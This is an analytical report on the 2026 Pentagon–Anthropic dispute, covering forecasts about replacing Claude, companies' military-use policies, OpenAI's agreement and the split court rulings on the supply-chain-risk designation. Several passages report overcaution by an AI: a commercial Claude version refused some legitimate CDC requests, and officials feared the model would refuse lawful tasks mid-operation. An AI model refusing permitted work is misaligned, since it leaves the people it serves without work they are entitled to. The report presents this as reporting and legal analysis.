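| A comparable tool on classified networks in three months or longer: late May or after | Unnamed sources, Defense One, February 26 | Pentagon raised the number of cleared frontier vendors from one to eight on May 1; Maven moved off Claude "months" before September 10 |
| Capability replaced in twelve months or longer: late February 2027 or after | Unnamed sources, Defense One, February 26 | About 90% of classified work moved in six and a half months |
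| Certification of a replacement in 12 to 18 months: March 2027 at the earliest | Joe Saunders, by name, Air Force Times | Same as above |
| Claude phased out in six months: late August | President Trump's order, February 27 | About 10% still to move on September 10 |
| More frontier models on GenAI.mil "before summer" | Unnamed defense official, Defense One, February 26 | August 31, about ten weeks late |
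| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil in "early July" | OpenAI, Konkel and Kelley, June 16 | August 31, about eight weeks late |
| No Grok deployment announced | Tucker, August 31, 9 a.m. | Announced by 5 p.m. the same day |

The three-month estimate is hard to fault, partly because "or longer" allows for almost any outcome. The vendors were cleared to install their models after nine weeks, but that doesn't show that a replacement was working by then, and Michael did not date the Maven move more precisely. The twelve-month estimate looks too long, though it could still be defended if "replace the capability" meant matching everything that people had built with Claude. Michael's figure of 90% of work moved doesn't measure that. It might count systems, users or queries, and what remained would look different in each case.

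Saunders may have been wrong because he assumed officials would follow normal procedure. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon's January AI strategy created a board that could waive testing and contracting requirements not set by law, and it called for frontier models to be in use within 30 days of release. They argue that the department had not expanded its capacity to evaluate models to match the larger number of vendors. If officials shortened the certification, the switch was fast because they did less of the work Saunders expected. The switch may instead have been easier than he expected, and its speed alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

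### What the sources stood to gain

People who had built their work on Claude had reason to describe a switch as slow and wasteful. The contractor who told Reuters that Claude "is the best" and that Grok gave inconsistent answers may have been right, but would also have had to rebuild things. A long estimate of the time needed to replace Claude gave Anthropic leverage, because the Pentagon would have to negotiate if it couldn't switch. The contract itself mattered less to the company, since its $200 million ceiling was about 1.4 percent of the $14 billion in annual revenue that Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported.

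Pentagon officials had the opposite interest. The prospect of a quick replacement made their threat credible in February, and a successful one vindicated it in September, when Michael said that the transition had "been great". A senior administration official told Axios that competing models "are just behind" in specialized government uses. This remark is better evidence than most of the others because it weakened the administration's own bargaining position.

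An unnamed official can also make a threat without committing the department to it. On February 25, a defense official told Defense One that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth "will not hesitate" to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private companies' production. The next day, the Pentagon's spokesman listed the consequences of refusal under his own name but did not mention invoking the act.

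Seven rows are too few to establish an accuracy rate for unnamed sources, especially when several depend on one official's account of the outcome. They also don't show that named sources forecast better, since Saunders gave his name and had the longest estimate. People attached to Claude overestimated how long replacing it would take, and people promoting new products predicted launch dates that were too early. These errors fit the speakers' interests, but ordinary optimism about software schedules would explain the late launches just as well.

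The unnamed sources were more accurate about the present than about how long replacing Claude would take. Michael later confirmed on the record that the Pentagon had relied on a single model, and he implicitly confirmed that Maven had used Claude when he said the Maven work had moved off Anthropic. A well-placed person could have known both facts at the time, but the time needed to replace Claude depended on decisions the Pentagon had not yet made.

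## What the written terms and court rulings show about the dispute over use

Anthropic lost its place on the classified networks because of a dispute that began over two restrictions in its terms of use. OpenAI and Google had already loosened their own rules on military work when the dispute began.

### How the companies' rules changed

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". Under the rewritten policy, customers still could not harm people or "develop or use weapons", but the policy no longer mentioned "military and warfare", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

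OpenAI's old wording seemed to rule out any work for an army, even paperwork. The new wording leaves it unclear whether many uses between paperwork and weapons are allowed. For example, software that helps an officer choose a target is not a weapon, but the officer will then use one. OpenAI's spokesperson would not say whether the rule against harm covered all military use. The old ban may have been weaker than it looked, since in 2023 OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce it.

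In February 2025, Google deleted from its AI principles a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. The revised principles call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights but no longer rule out any type of product. International law permits most weapons, so the principles no longer stop Google from working on them.

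Anthropic had also relaxed its rules. By January 2026, its terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either restriction and could not see what the military typed, so it relied on the military to comply.

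Defense One also reported that in the last week of February Anthropic replaced some of its safety commitments with "nonbinding but publicly declared targets". Many readers saw this as a retreat from the company's central promise. The policy covers how Anthropic develops its models, not how customers may use them, and the two restrictions did not change.

### What "all lawful purposes" leaves to the law

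Hegseth's AI strategy of January 9, 2026 required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The requirement appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", which partly supports Tucker's headline that ethics were out. Under such a clause, the law sets the limits on use. A company's own restriction matters only where the law allows a use that the company would refuse.

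In February Defense One pointed out that Congress had passed no limits on autonomous weapons, although the Pentagon had set some in its own policy, Directive 3000.09. The directive requires testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, and a defense secretary can rewrite it. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told Defense One that the dispute showed that Congress needed to pass binding rules on AI in national security.

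Surveillance is a harder case because many laws already restrict it. But government agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without the warrant they might need to demand the same data from a phone company. A language model could combine millions of these records into profiles that would once have taken a large team of analysts to compile. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that AI made surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) also argued in a court brief that existing law was inadequate.

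The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that it wanted either use, calling the idea a false narrative "peddled by leftists in the media". If he was right, Anthropic's restrictions would have had little practical effect on the Pentagon, and the real objection was to letting a supplier set them.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on February 27, the day of Trump's order against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main clauses, which let the Pentagon use the company's models "for all lawful purposes" with some conditions.

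The Pentagon may not use the models to independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause doesn't prohibit this use when no law, regulation, or policy requires human control. Anthropic's restriction had no such exception.

The first version prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Almost any procedure could count as a constraint, and data sold by brokers may not count as private. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the original wording "left legitimate questions unanswered" about legal forms of surveillance, TechRadar reported.

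On March 2, OpenAI announced new wording that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by buying or using commercial personal data. The mention of commercial data is a substantial improvement, because existing law often allows the government to buy and use it. But the clause opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it adds nothing to those laws. The ban also does not cover unintentional surveillance, although Anthropic had warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement, but it did not quote a clause to that effect.

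OpenAI says the wording is only one of several protections. It runs the models only in the cloud, controls the software that checks how people use them, and involves employees with security clearances. It argued that this gave its agreement more safeguards than Anthropic's. It has a good case on enforcement, because a company that can detect a forbidden use can block it, which Anthropic could not do. OpenAI also said that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself. This argument is weaker, because a model in a data center could direct a drone over a communications link.

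The company also said the contract continues to apply today's laws and policies even if the government later changes them. The published text partly supports this because it cites the 2023 version of the weapons directive, but the clause on human control refers to law and policy without giving a date.

The Intercept (2026) criticized OpenAI's "muddled messaging" during the week of the revision. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the deal "looked opportunistic", according to Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*.

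### From the talks to the designation

The Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a version of Claude for GenAI.mil in the fall of 2025. The Pentagon told the company to drop all its usage restrictions, and Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. From December 4 to March 4, Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Michael later said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. He treated this as a demand for a role in military operations. The proposal also offered more flexibility, though it would have been of little use to a commander in the middle of an operation.

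Another disagreement followed the January 3 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Michael said the question raised doubts about whether the company might stop its software from working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

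Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Axios was the first to report the ultimatum. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The court record therefore supports the unnamed official who had told Defense One about the threat to invoke the act.

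Defense One reported both sides' arguments two days later. Michael said the model might learn what troops were trying to do during a mission and stop working, which he called "a risk I cannot take." Anthropic's executives replied that AI's unpredictability was the reason for the restrictions. They could not guarantee that Claude would act safely in lethal operations without meaningful human supervision, and they did not think it was safe for mass surveillance.

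Both sides worried that the model was unreliable. Michael feared that Claude would refuse a legitimate order, while Anthropic feared that it would carry out a task badly and kill the wrong people. Testing can reduce both risks, but removing a contractual restriction fixes neither, because a contract's wording doesn't change how a model behaves.

Michael's example was imprecise about the technology. A deployed Claude model does not learn during a mission, and Anthropic gave the California court unrebutted evidence that it could not alter or shut down a model on the Pentagon's systems. But the model can refuse a request because of its training. In 2025 a commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic and its partners worked to fix the problem. Pentagon staff were using a different version with fewer restrictions, so the incident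 does not show how often Claude would refuse requests in military use.

Amodei rejected the Pentagon's terms on February 26. Trump announced his government-wide ban at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, and a little over an hour later Hegseth barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal designation, dated March 3, was much narrower. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon.

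On the morning of March 4, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Do the two threats contradict each other?

Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. But a tool can be essential while its supplier is unreliable, and a military that depends on a single supplier has more to lose if that supplier refuses. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argued that a supplier's power to withhold or alter a technology creates a risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage. Hegseth had also presented the threats as alternatives, and a negotiator can make two incompatible threats without believing the premises of both.

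Amodei's argument is stronger against the claim that Anthropic might secretly corrupt its software, because it would make little sense to protect the military by forcing a suspected saboteur to keep supplying it with an AI model. The argument does not work against a fear of refusal. The courts later disagreed about whether the law required a fear of sabotage or a fear of refusal.

### Two statutes and two rulings

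Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under the two statutes the Pentagon used go to different courts. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, also ruled on Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, which were not before the appeals court in Washington.

| | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 supply-chain law |
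| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest term for the threat | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Was the action retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No | Yes, because notice after the decision was enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2-1 |

Lin read § 3252 as covering covert acts, such as planting malicious code, but not open insistence on a contract term. She also found serious faults in the procedure. The Pentagon's regulations called for a risk assessment from its intelligence undersecretary, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. His four-page memo was dated one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation, and the record contained no discussion of what milder measures the Pentagon had considered.

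In finding retaliation, she relied heavily on the government's own words. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance". But the emails had stayed respectful, and the Pentagon raised no supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. Defense One's unnamed sources had also said in February that the talks were fairly normal until they became public.

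The government reasonably replied that it acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term, and that it kept negotiating after the company's public criticism. Lin answered that the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years while praising Claude. That answer is not conclusive, because Hegseth's January strategy had since made the new term mandatory. Still, Anthropic's refusal to sign would explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth told contractors to end all business with the company. The government conceded that he had no legal authority for that order.

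The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the broader statute. Writing for the majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that the Maduro episode left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why".

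The majority also addressed the evidence that Anthropic had no remote "kill switch", reasoning that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic would decide how to train them. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer had warned at the May hearing of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer said that a department that didn't trust the company could simply stop doing business with it. The majority thought that checking every contractor's use of Claude would be too slow and uncertain, and that Hegseth could choose a "clean break".

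Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she concluded that all of these refer to deliberate, deceptive acts. In her view, the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same treatment.

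OpenAI's agreement shows why that warning matters. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety software and can update it while the Pentagon is using the models, which is more control than Anthropic had over a model already in use. The majority's definition covers a supplier's power to deny a function, whatever the supplier's motives, so the Pentagon could apply it to OpenAI if the two disagreed about what was lawful. Even if a later secretary never did so, the threat would strengthen the Pentagon's position in any negotiation.

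The courts disagreed about the meaning of a supply-chain risk because they were applying different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They also disagreed about free speech, which the difference in statutes does not explain. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions, while the D.C. Circuit attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of the contract term. The government's filings in California make the D.C. Circuit's explanation harder to accept. In them, the government said the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter its model regardless of the contract's terms. Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have protected the company.

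In Defense One's same-day coverage of the appeals ruling, Croxton noted that the label "is more typically assigned to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments". That understates how unusual the case was, because specialists told Bloomberg Law that no American company had ever received it (*Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment*, 2026). The two opinions add the legal explanation: § 3252 requires an adversary, while the 2018 law requires only a person.

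### The request for a rehearing

Two days after Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, Frazier (2026) argued in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Morse thought the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

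In the original appeal, former national security officials, retired military officers and employees of OpenAI and Google, among others, filed briefs supporting Anthropic, while AFPI filed the only outside brief for the government. The briefs show how worried others were about the precedent, but the judges were not weighing the case by the number of briefs on each side.

Summaries of the case are worth checking against the opinions. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gets Henderson's dissent backwards, stating that she thought Anthropic fit the definition of a supply-chain risk. The request was still pending in late November, and the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remained in force.
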